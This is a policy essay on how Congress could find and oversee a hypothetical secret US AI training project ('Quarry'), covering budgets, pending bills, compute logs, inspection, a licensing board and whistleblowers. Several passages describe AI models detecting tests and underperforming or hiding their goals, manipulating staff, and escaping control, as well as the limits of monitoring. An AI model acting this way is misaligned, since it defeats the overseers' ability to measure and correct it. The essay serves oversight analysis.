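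Officials who receive one-time funding have less reason to return to Congress and explain how they are using it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican majority argued for steady annual funding in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Its stated reason was good military planning, but the argument also applies to oversight. The majority's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the administration's reconciliation requests into the ordinary budget. MeriTalk's list of the transferred items includes missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions, but does not mention the AI infrastructure.

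Congress is unlikely to approve the $46 billion through reconciliation. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat among the Senate's defence appropriators, said that Congress was "out of time" for it, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Republican votes alone will not be enough to pass such a package. The administration will probably have to ask the appropriators for the money, and they can attach conditions.

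Intelligence spending is harder to follow. Press reports in 2026 described a request for about $9 billion to buy AI chips for the spy agencies, as well as a reprogramming of about $800 million. The $9 billion equals about 11 per cent of the year's request for the National Intelligence Program. If the agencies gave the usual notice, a few members of Congress heard about the $800 million before it was spent. But they could not infer much about the purpose from the number of chips, because the chips that run a finished model for thousands of analysts can also train a new one.

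ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* puts the 2027 request for military intelligence at $50 billion, compared with $31 billion disclosed for 2026. The public does not know what the extra $19 billion would buy. It might as easily go to satellites, drones or the cost of fighting Iran as to AI. Senate appropriators also added a $2.1 billion "classified adjustment" to the budget for military space launches. Sums of this size could cover a large AI project, but they are not evidence that the secret budget contains one.

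### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A public dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers has revealed more about the terms on which the military uses AI than any of these budget documents. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

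In May the Pentagon announced new agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not with Anthropic. The dispute was still going on in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*.

Some people admire Anthropic for holding out, and others think a private company should not tell an elected government how to defend the country. Both groups have reason to be uncomfortable about Congress's absence. The limits in dispute were contract terms that Congress had no part in writing, so even if they are good, they protect the public only while the Pentagon uses that supplier. If they are bad, legislators should have been the ones to overrule them.

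Congress also learned about the terms because the two sides disagreed. A company that accepted every condition would have had no reason to complain, and its contract might have gone unnoticed. Members have asked for investigations of the dispute, but these remain requests, and a member who does not chair a committee generally cannot compel anyone to hand over documents.

### The bills in Congress

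Congress has responded with many proposals but has enacted very little. The table shows where the main proposals stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | What Congress would learn or control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | A Pentagon report on very advanced AI, including AGI | Enacted in December 2025 |
| Senate intelligence bill for 2027, Title VII | Notice of novel uses of AI by intelligence agencies | Proposed; committee approved it in May |
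| House intelligence bill for 2027 | More financial information from the agencies, with more investment in AI | Proposed; committee approved it in July |
| Defence authorisation bill for 2027 | Possible provisions on AGI and chip exports | Proposed; no final text |
| Senate bill S. 5601 | Notice of serious security incidents at large AI suppliers | Proposed; with the Senate Armed Services Committee |
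| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, and audits of AI that helps to build its successors | Proposed; its sponsor is rewriting it |
| Investigation of the Anthropic dispute | Contract terms and the reasons for the Pentagon's decisions | Requested only |

The measure that was enacted is modest. It required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI to study how AGI might arrive, what rivals are doing about it and how the military should respond. The steering committee's report to Congress's defence committees is due on 31 January 2027, almost the same time as the Super Intelligence Force's report to Trump. If both reports arrive, legislators could ask why the two differ.

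Title VII of the Senate intelligence bill contains eleven sections on AI. Several concern its use by intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence would have to review the use of AI in choosing targets for lethal attacks, and agencies would have to label AI's contribution to that work. Researchers would study whether AI could accidentally escalate a conflict. Other sections would help AI companies, for example through a three-year pilot programme in which the NSA shares threat information with leading developers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also wants an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the government licenses certain exports of AI technology or joins an AI agreement with a foreign government.

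Section 705, which would require recurring reports on novel uses of AI before deployment, would be the most useful provision for finding a secret programme. Under existing law, officials and legislators can argue about what is significant enough to report. A specific duty would make it harder for officials to justify leaving out a new kind of AI system.

However, the duty would apply only once an agency deployed a system, and the agency could spend two years training a model before then. No section of Title VII would require an agency to report that it had begun training one. If an intelligence agency ran Quarry as a controlled access programme, the existing rules on such programmes would require earlier notice than section 705. If the Pentagon ran it outside the intelligence agencies, section 705 might not apply until an intelligence agency wanted to use the finished model.

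Under the bill, the director of national intelligence would decide which uses are "novel". The director currently also leads the president's effort to keep America ahead in AI, and might honestly regard a more powerful version of an existing system as an upgrade, even if it could do things the old one could not. The committees would then receive no notice of a change that they might have considered novel.

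The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3. Ron Wyden had submitted two amendments to the classified annex because he was worried about particular secret activities. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that they had missed the committee's deadline, and the Republican majority upheld him by 9 to 8. Wyden said that in more than 25 years he could not recall the committee refusing to consider an amendment to the annex. He and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, voted against the bill, partly because the annex supported the secret activities that worried Wyden.

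Nothing in the senators' published statements indicates that these activities involve AI. They may have meant surveillance, a covert action or something else. The episode matters because these senators knew about secret activities that troubled them and still could not get a closed debate among colleagues with the same clearances. Better reporting rules would not have helped, because the obstacle was the committee's majority.

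The House intelligence committee's bill also combines support for AI with closer supervision. It prioritises AI, oversight reform and financial accountability, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). The old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy similarly supervised atomic energy closely while strongly favouring its expansion.

The 2027 defence bill may still change a good deal. Members have proposed amendments on AGI, but these have no effect while negotiators are still settling the final text. Restrictions on chip exports have better prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that both Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, want them in the bill. The bill could still fail or run late, because Congress also has to settle the defence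 budget and government funding runs out on 11 December. Relations between Congress and the Pentagon are also poor, and *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between them.

S. 5601 would instead use the Pentagon's buying power to get information from companies. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced it on 29 September, and *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) covered it in October. The bill would apply to companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

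Such a contractor would have to describe how it vets staff, controls access and protects its models from theft, and to confirm the information every 90 days. If anything posed an acute risk to national security, the contractor would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon. The secretary of defence would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. In the best case, legislators would hear about a stolen model within ten days.

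The bill is mainly about espionage and theft. But the 72-hour rule covers any "development" that presents an acute risk, and a model that suddenly became far more capable might qualify. Companies would probably prefer a narrower reading, since few want to tell a customer that their product has become a danger to the country. The Pentagon would have to settle the point when it writes the regulations.

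### Money that Congress does not vote

Most of these tools depend on government spending, but private investors and customers fund most work on the strongest AI models. A $200 million Pentagon contract is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on research. Such a company could train a model without public money, and Congress would not see it in any appropriation.

Suppose Quarry is a private model. A company builds a $20 billion data centre with its investors' money and trains Quarry there in 2027. It tells a few officials what to expect, and they reply that the government would be very interested. Late that year it gives the NSA early access under the voluntary scheme. In early 2028 a Pentagon office signs a $150 million contract to use the model, and an intelligence agency then does the same.

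Under existing law, the defence committees would be entitled to notice if the Pentagon made its work with Quarry a special access programme. The first sum to appear in the budget would be the $150 million, probably as part of a larger line for software. If the pending bills became law, section 705 would also require notice before the intelligence agency began a novel use, and S. 5601 would require reports on the company's security once it sought the contract. All of these steps might come after the model had been trained, and the model would still exist if Congress cancelled the contract.

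It would also be unclear whether this was a state project. The company chose to build the model and paid for it, while officials encouraged the work, tested the model and became customers. A legislator might see a government programme run through a private firm to avoid oversight. The company could answer, perhaps truthfully, that it would have built the model without the encouragement. The laws on secret programmes do not specify how much encouragement makes a private project a public one.

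Private funding has some advantages for openness. Engineers at a private laboratory have not usually signed the secrecy agreements that bind people in a special access programme. They can resign and explain why, and many talk to reporters. Companies also like to announce their successes. A state laboratory of the same size would probably be easier to hide. But a company can keep its best model and its plans as trade secrets, and it has no duty to keep any committee "fully and currently informed".

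Congress can learn about private activity from records that companies must file with the government. In November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released export licensing records. According to Lau and colleagues, the records showed that officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May, though none had been shipped by then. These records existed because exporters need a licence. American companies don't need one to buy the same chips for use at home, so Mast could not have requested a similar file on Quarry.

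A law that regulated developers directly would avoid the problem because it would apply no matter who was paying. The FRONTIER Act, in the version Trahan is rewriting, would require companies to report more safety incidents. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, which many researchers regard as a likely route to superintelligence. But the reports might not reach the intelligence committees, and a purely government project might fall outside a law written for companies. Congress would need both kinds of rule to cover both versions of Quarry.

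### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The senior Democrats on the defence and intelligence committees should already receive the same restricted briefings as the Republican chairs, even on waived special access programmes, so they may know about a project like Quarry. The main change for a secret AI programme will be that, from January, they can call hearings on it, issue subpoenas and write the first draft of the classified annex.

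A single seat can matter on the Senate intelligence committee, where Republicans defeated two of Wyden's other amendments, including one on whistleblower protection, by the same margin of 9 to 8. With a Democratic majority, such proposals could pass, and amendments to the annex would at least get a debate. The committee might still not cut the activities that worried Wyden, because five of the six non-Republican members other than him and Heinrich supported the bill, and only Jon Ossoff voted against it.

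New laws will be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need four Republicans, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in both parties in ideas ranging from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, but predicts that divided government will make any particular law uncertain.

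Congress can refuse money more easily than it can pass a prohibition, because either chamber can decline to approve the $46 billion for AI infrastructure and the president cannot veto a refusal. Appropriators could also fund the buildings but withhold money for chips until they know what the Pentagon plans to train. They would have less influence over work already under way with money from earlier years, and none over a model that a company is paying for.

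Democrats have not decided who should lead on AI. Jeffries, the likely Speaker, did not rule out a special House panel when asked in October, but some future committee chairs have lobbied against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but he lost the party leadership contest to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not taken a position. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They hope to respond quickly when an AI system fails, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

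The administration is preparing for the new majority too. In mid-November Will Scharf, the White House counsel, told agencies to get his office's approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. On 20 November Trump signed an order requiring federal contractors to coordinate their answers to congressional inquiries with the White House and withhold any communications that it considers privileged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). A company that refuses could lose its contracts.

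The order seems to have been aimed mainly at investigations of corruption, including contracts for companies linked to Trump's family. But it applies to every federal contractor, including the AI companies that supply the Pentagon. Executive privilege protects some confidential discussions within the executive branch, but courts have never treated it as unlimited. A committee could probably win some of these disputes, though a case can take years, and a company might train several generations of models before a judge rules.

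According to *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026), the wording covers requests about contractors' "communications or work with the executive branch", so a committee could still ask a company how much computing power it used for its latest model and what the model can do, as long as the questions concerned the company's own research. If the company had trained the model partly for the Pentagon, it might have to choose between defying a subpoena and risking its government contracts.

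## Whether a committee could find and check a hidden AI project

The new committee chairs could use their powers on Quarry only if they knew or suspected it existed. If officials had followed the reporting rules, a few members would already know about it. If officials had broken the rules, or left the work to a company the rules do not cover, a committee would have to look for physical and financial evidence.

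### What a large training project leaves behind

Anyone who trains a leading AI model from scratch needs several things that are hard to hide, besides a great deal of money:

- Chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that, if trends hold, the largest training run of late 2027 could need the computing power of about 2.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Very few companies make such chips, and they know who buys them.
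- Electricity. A one-gigawatt site draws as much power as about a million American homes. Quartz (2026) compares this to the output of a large nuclear power plant.
- Buildings. The chips would overheat without rows of enormous chillers, which show up in satellite pictures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the pictures with building permits to estimate how much power each site can use.
- Builders and engineers. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which is planned to reach five gigawatts, will employ more than 7,500 construction workers at its peak, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI pożera Amerykę. Gigantyczne centra danych potrzebują już własnych elektrowni*. The engineers who can train a leading model are much scarcer. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that background checks can take months or years, and that many engineers would choose a start-up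 over an isolated government site.

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for the firm Gladstone AI in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Everyone they asked agreed that the United States could not hide the energy use of a superintelligence project from its adversaries. China might therefore know about Quarry's data centre before most members of Congress did, which weakens the case for hiding the site from those members.

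Satellite pictures can show a data centre but not whether it is training a secret model. Five American sites were due to reach one gigawatt in 2026, so pictures alone would not be enough to find Quarry.

### One gigawatt in the federal budget

Suppose the government builds Quarry a data centre with one gigawatt of power for its servers. Epoch AI puts the typical price at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of about $30 billion for a one-gigawatt site in Texas, while BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* gives $45 billion to $55 billion. Different definitions of a one-gigawatt site can explain some of the gap, because a site that draws one gigawatt in total has less than that left for its servers after cooling.

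The sites that Epoch AI tracked took between one and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. If Quarry's took two, construction would cost $22 billion a year. That is 27 per cent of the $81.9 billion requested for the National Intelligence Program for 2027, and anyone who read the secret schedule would notice it. But the Senate Appropriations Committee puts the 2027 request for its defence bill at $1,072.7 billion, and $22 billion is only 2 per cent of that. (The two sums overlap, since the defence bill also funds intelligence agencies, as Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* explains.)

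A finished site costs less per year than it cost to build. Epoch AI estimates the annual cost at $8.5 billion, including electricity, staff, upkeep and a yearly share of the price of the chips and buildings. That would rise to about $13 billion if the chips lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if they lasted seven. Electricity would cost roughly $590 million a year on Epoch's assumptions about prices and use.

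Spending of $8.5 billion a year would be about a tenth of the intelligence request, so the intelligence committees' staff would almost certainly ask what it was for. It would be 0.8 per cent of the defence request, and would fit several times over inside the Pentagon's single public line for classified research. Quarry's managers could therefore hide the project much more easily in the Pentagon than in an intelligence agency.

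Officials might not need to hide the building. At Epoch's price, the $46 billion requested for government-owned AI infrastructure would buy slightly more than one gigawatt of servers. If Congress approved the money for ordinary military computing, officials could train Quarry on the same machines. Members would know where the site was and what it cost, but not that it was also being used to train Quarry.

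A large enough project would be hard for anyone to hide. Harris and Harris expect a full national project to cost considerably more than $300 billion a year, over a quarter of the defence request. A smaller country would also struggle to hide a large site. Figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* imply that a one-gigawatt site would need about 3 per cent of Britain's generating capacity.

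### How the evidence shrinks

The calculation changes if the government rents computing power instead of building anything. In that case, the table uses Epoch's annual cost, without adding a profit for the owner.

| How Quarry gets its computing power or model | Cost in one year | Share of intelligence request | Share of defence request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds its own one-gigawatt site over two years | $22 billion | 27% | 2% |
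| Uses a finished site of that size all year | $8.5 billion | 10% | 0.8% |
| Rents a quarter of a company's site for six months | $1.1 billion | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Does the same work with a tenth of the computing power | $0.1 billion | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| Buys the use of a company's finished model | $0.2 billion | 0.24% | 0.02% |

If officials rent part of a company's data centre, satellite pictures won't reveal the project, because the company would have built the site anyway. The contract may also look like any other purchase of cloud computing. A $200 million contract for a finished model, about the sum David Rush took from the government with his invented programme, is even harder to notice.

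More efficient training methods could make even the training run hard to find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that AI projects are probably easy to see now because the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but warns that this could change. If engineers learned to do the same work with a tenth of the chips, a run that now needs 250 megawatts would need 25, which is less than the capacity of many ordinary data centres.

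A committee would do better to search for computing power than for buildings. It could require every department to list the AI computing power it owns, rents or receives free, with the name of the official responsible, and then compare the list with the records of chip suppliers and cloud companies. Officials could still leave Quarry off the list, but they would be lying about something outsiders could check. President Trump's November order on federal contractors would probably slow the comparison, since companies would have to consult the White House before answering.

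### What an inspector would have to see

A committee that found a hidden project would still have to check what it was computing. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that inspectors at a nuclear plant can tell fuel from bomb material by measuring how far the uranium has been enriched. Inspectors at a data centre would find no physical difference between a permitted computation and a forbidden one, so they would need the project's own records and a way to test them.

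A committee should first ask for the compute logs, which show what jobs ran on which chips and for how long. An inspector can compare them with the electricity meter readings. If the logs account for 60 per cent of the site's capacity in March but the electricity used is consistent with 85 per cent, either the machines were wasting power or somebody ran a job that is not in the logs. Managers could falsify both records, but they would need more people's help than to falsify the logs alone.

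Safety incidents need a similar record, covering events such as a model getting round its restrictions or an employee copying files without permission. The House version of the 2027 defence bill would create a Pentagon programme to report and track AI incidents, including those during development and testing, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. If the programme survives in the final law, the defence committees could ask for the whole record instead of relying on managers to mention the worst cases.

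An inspector would also want to know how much of the research AI is doing. Useful evidence would include whether a person or an AI chose each experiment and wrote the code, and how many hours people spent reviewing it. This could help distinguish a project in which engineers use AI to write code from one in which AI agents design the next model and people approve the results.

Test results are the hardest evidence to interpret. Suppose a briefing slide shows that Quarry's model scored 40 per cent on a test of hacking skill. The committee could not tell from the score whether the model was mediocre at hacking, had been given poor instructions by the testers, or had done badly on purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, and warns that they might underperform or conceal their goals.

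Inspectors can reduce this uncertainty by disguising tests as ordinary work, comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in daily use, and retraining a copy to see whether its score suddenly jumps. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and inspectors can read it. But Harris and Harris doubt this will work for long, because future models may reason in a form that people cannot follow. None of these methods can prove that a model is safe, but together they would give a committee much better evidence than a single score.

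Senator Rockefeller complained in 2003 that he could not evaluate what he was told without an engineer or a lawyer. A committee briefed on Quarry would have even more difficulty, because the project's own staff might have misread the tests, and then even an honest and well-informed official could be wrong.

### A board that could refuse permission

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a civilian board of technical experts do the checking. An act of Congress would give the board power to approve or block the largest training runs and the use of new models inside the project. Members would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as the contractors who work there.

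The proposed AI board's design borrows from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members to the nuclear safety board, subject to a Senate vote, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. The AI board's decisions would be binding, like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

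The project would need the board's permission at several checkpoints:

- before the main training run begins;
- after it ends, when engineers want to adapt the model for particular tasks;
- before staff use the model inside the project, for instance to do research;
- before anyone gives the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. American nuclear regulators expect something similar from reactor designers, who must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. The board could let the AI project continue only by a supermajority, which might mean four votes on a five-member board.

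Under the Hastings-Woodhouse plan, work would stop unless the board agreed to continue it, whereas a special access programme can go ahead after 30 days' notice unless Congress stops it. The plan would also avoid the bar on legislative vetoes, because Congress can no longer give one of its committees such a veto but can create a body within the executive branch whose permission is required.

In an emergency, the plan would let any technical employee call an immediate halt through a duty officer. The officer would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and a credible warning would reach the board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, which would limit the damage a saboteur could do with false alarms.

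The main difficulty is that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. A president who believed that China was close behind might veto the act to avoid those pauses, or appoint members who would accept a weak case. Congress would also have to decide whether the president could dismiss members at will, since a president with that power could easily replace a board that had just refused permission.

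Choosing the experts would be hard even without political pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, so a strong research record would not be enough to qualify someone as an adviser. The people who know most about the largest models often work for the companies that build them, and the project may already have hired these experts.

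The board could decide that a training run was too dangerous, but the president and other officials would keep control of strategy, such as whether to negotiate with a rival. Under the plan, the project's safety reports would go to the board, chosen executive officials and internal auditors. Congressional committees would receive the reports only if Congress wrote that into the law.

One practical advantage is that Congress could pass the law before any project existed. If the law covered every federal training run above a certain size, readers could not tell from its public text whether Quarry existed.

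### Auditors and technical staff

A board that met at a few checkpoints would need others to watch the project in between. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an audit team to look for weaknesses in the safety work, and a separate group to estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. The separation matters because people who have to keep a project moving may be tempted to underestimate the risk. The estimates would still be rough, since experts disagree widely about the dangers and have no established way to measure them.

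The auditors could work for a special inspector general. Congress has created such posts for particular programmes before, such as one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand an agency's records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers. The Pentagon's inspector general also reports to Congress twice a year, which gives legislators a source of information outside the chain of command. But Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that existing inspectors general or the Government Accountability Office have enough technical expertise to judge an advanced AI project.

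Congress would need some of that expertise itself. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy borrowed it from the weapons laboratories, and a modern committee could start with four or five engineers allowed to examine Quarry's logs and run tests. In its August 2026 report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called for faster clearances or one-time read-ins for leading AI companies and researchers, so they could help counter foreign threats. The same arrangement could let independent researchers advise the committee.

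Requiring security clearances would shrink the pool of experts a committee could hire. AI Frontiers reports that by some measures nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, and investigators might be unable to complete background checks on many of them. Good pay would help attract the rest, but a committee could hardly match what an AI company offers.

Simple security rules could make the auditors' work easier. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data. If Quarry required two signatures to delete a test result or change a compute log, including one from the inspector general's staff, a manager could not secretly remove unfavourable records.

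### Gladstone's plan for overseers and engineers

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris report that some AI companies use their policy teams as a "smokescreen" to filter what the government hears. They heard private complaints about this from dozens of people in government and the companies. Some officials knew they were not getting the full story, and many engineers wanted to tell them but could not get permission.

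The proposed remedy is for overseers to talk to the technical researchers "directly and constantly", with protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems. A committee aide who could speak to the A-12's cost analysts every month would have had a good chance of hearing their warnings.

Harris and Harris also want checks on the people in charge, since a small group with a controllable superintelligence might use it to escape the law. They take the nuclear chain of command as a starting point. Major decisions might need several independent approvals, and nobody should be able to consult a highly persuasive model alone. The plan would require a way to halt development if there were a serious security breach, if the system looked too difficult to control, or if oversight were about to fail.

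Harris and Harris leave much of this open, including how many people should approve a major decision and who should test the chain of command. They say that the project should answer to elected representatives, but do not give any particular committee the power to stop it. They also want the United States to build a large lead over China and keep sensitive decisions among few people, which would make it harder to give legislators broad access.

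Their funding proposal could weaken Congress further. They suggest that private investors keep paying to make the models more capable, in return for some of the profits, while the government pays for security, control and oversight. If Congress then cut the project's budget, it would be cutting the safety work. Legislators who wanted to slow the project would need a law that applied to the private money too.

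### The complaint that took nine months

Even well-placed auditors may learn about a problem only because an employee tells them. The law protects some whistleblowers, but its tests don't always suit AI. Since 2013, it has protected employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who thought Quarry's model was hiding its abilities might be unable to say what harm it would do, or when. Hastings-Woodhouse favours a looser test, under which the engineer would need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

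The plan also includes a formal channel for dissent, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel examines an employee's technical objection and the employee can appeal. On the AI project, a representative could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. The channel might resolve many disputes without involving Congress, but it would be less useful if the project's leaders were the problem.

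A complaint can take months to reach Congress. In May 2025 someone filed an "urgent concern" with the inspector general of the intelligence agencies. The law allows such a person to contact the intelligence committees, but only after receiving instructions on how to do so securely. The inspector general did not show the complaint to the Gang of Eight until 2 February 2026, about nine months after it was filed.

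*Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, includes a letter about the delay from Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees. The inspector general gave several reasons for it, including a claim by Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, that her acting general counsel had never told her she still had to provide instructions to the whistleblower. According to the letter, the whistleblower had still not received them on 24 February.

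The eight leaders then received a heavily redacted complaint. When they asked for the intelligence report behind it, Gabbard's office said it could not supply an unredacted copy because of executive privilege. Warner and Himes, both opponents of the administration, called this unprecedented and asked whether the president had claimed the privilege. The public cannot judge how serious the complaint was. But the director must provide the instructions even if the inspector general finds a complaint not credible, so a weak complaint would not excuse the delay.

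Although the whistleblower had used the official channel and the inspector general had eventually passed the complaint on, some of the best-informed members of Congress still could not see the evidence. If the complaint had been about Quarry, the model might have been finished before those members read the complaint.

The Senate intelligence bill's seven-day deadline for security instructions would fix one part of this, but it would not settle arguments about privilege or redaction. Ron Wyden welcomed the deadline but warned in his minority views that some whistleblowers fear retaliation and do not want agency directors to see the details of their complaints. He also noted that the bill left out protections that earlier versions had included, in some cases for five years. A separate channel to a committee's own cleared engineers would help, provided that employees could not lose a clearance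 or a job for using it.

### Annual reports and faster research

The defence committees receive the normal report on special access programmes once a year. That may be enough for an aircraft that takes a decade to develop. If AI doubled the speed of Quarry's research, each report would cover what used to be two years of work. In a more extreme example from Hastings-Woodhouse, AI makes development 30 times as fast. Each report would then cover 30 years of progress at the old rate, and more than 22 years of progress would happen during a nine-month delay to a complaint.

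Real progress might not accelerate that much, because experiments take time and chips are limited. Even a smaller acceleration would be a problem, because people would not read test results any faster. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that a project running 30 times faster could need at least 30 times as many hours of human review. The plan would therefore set a firm limit on how much AI could speed up the work.

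More frequent reports would help a little. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends quarterly reports, and an extra one whenever the project increases its "effective compute" by a set amount or a model shows a dangerous ability from a set list. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods, so the trigger would still work if engineers achieved more with the same chips. In 2025 OpenAI's safety rules called for new tests at every doubling, while Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one.

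The model for urgent warnings is a government alert system called CRITIC. In its first year, around 1960, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A similar alert could go to committee leaders as well as the president, but Congress would find it hard to act on a warning that quickly. Members may be in their home states, and a vote to cut off funding can take months.

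### Stop conditions written in advance

Congress could avoid some of this delay by deciding beforehand what would stop the project, much as the anti-satellite law of 1985 set out in advance what would end the ban. A law on Quarry could let each permission to train last for 90 days and then expire unless the board renewed it. Work would also have to stop if:

- more than 2 per cent of the computing power used was missing from the logs;
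- testers found that a model had deliberately underperformed;
- AI sped up the research beyond the agreed limit;
- managers failed to report a serious incident within two days.

These numbers are only illustrations, and good ones would be hard to choose. Strict limits would cause false alarms that stop harmless work and that engineers would start to ignore, while loose limits might never apply. Hastings-Woodhouse found that AI companies' own danger thresholds were often vague, and that many tests measured abilities well below the level that could cause catastrophe. Managers might also divide a project into smaller runs or redefine an incident to stay within the rules.

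Automatic conditions would still work better than annual reports when something changed suddenly, because nobody would have to win a vote while the work continued. They would work less well against unforeseen dangers, but the expiry date helps because the board could cite a reason not on the list when refusing to renew permission. Reports would remain useful for revising the conditions as the technology changed.

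The conditions would also depend on honest measurements. If Quarry's managers supplied all the data, they could keep the project running by reporting normal results. Inspectors from outside the project should read the meters and run some of the tests themselves. If they have doubts, work should stop while they investigate, since a missing log is easy to explain away and it may be impossible to recover a model that escapes control.

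A president would probably demand the power to override a stop in an emergency. Congress could require the president to send written reasons within 48 hours to the full committees, not just their leaders, and could limit the override to 30 days unless both chambers voted to extend it. These limits would prevent one decision from cancelling the whole system. But during a race the president could claim an emergency to override almost every stop, and members who feared the rival was still working might vote for the extension.

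## Whether oversight at home can restrain or reassure a rival

Members of Congress who let a project like Quarry continue will often do so because they fear what a rival is doing. They have no direct power over the rival, but they can hold back their own state's project and hope the rival follows, or help set up an agreement that both states can check. In 1969 American legislators helped bring about a unilateral halt to their country's work on biological weapons. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning such weapons and secretly broke it.

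### The weapons that one side gave up

In the 1960s the US Army had a largely secret programme to turn diseases such as anthrax into weapons. Congress funded it without knowing its cost. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, quotes a complaint that nobody had been able to work out the total since 1964, because the research money was scattered through the defence budget "under uninformative descriptions". Richard McCarthy, a New York congressman, publicly asked whether the United States would respond to a germ attack with biological weapons of its own.

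A special Senate subcommittee chaired by Thomas McIntyre, a New Hampshire Democrat, examined the Pentagon's research plans, and in July 1969 the full committee cut the programme's funding. The Press' *CHEMICAL WARFARE U.S. Bid To Cut Programme* (1969) called this the first concrete step by Congress to curb the programme, and noted that the conservative committee usually defended the military. On 11 August the Senate voted 91 to 0 for an amendment by McIntyre that set controls on chemical and biological agents, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 62*.

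The resulting law took effect on 19 November. It required the secretary of defence to report to Congress on spending, at first twice a year (govinfo, 1994). Another section, still in the U.S. Code, restricts the use of money from "this Act or any other Act" to move deadly agents to or from military sites. Congress used similar wording against the anti-satellite missile in 1985.

Six days later President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Congress deserves some of the credit, because it had made the weapons a political liability. But Nixon's officials had been reviewing the programme since the spring, and many of them thought germ weapons were unreliable and that a country with nuclear weapons could easily give them up.

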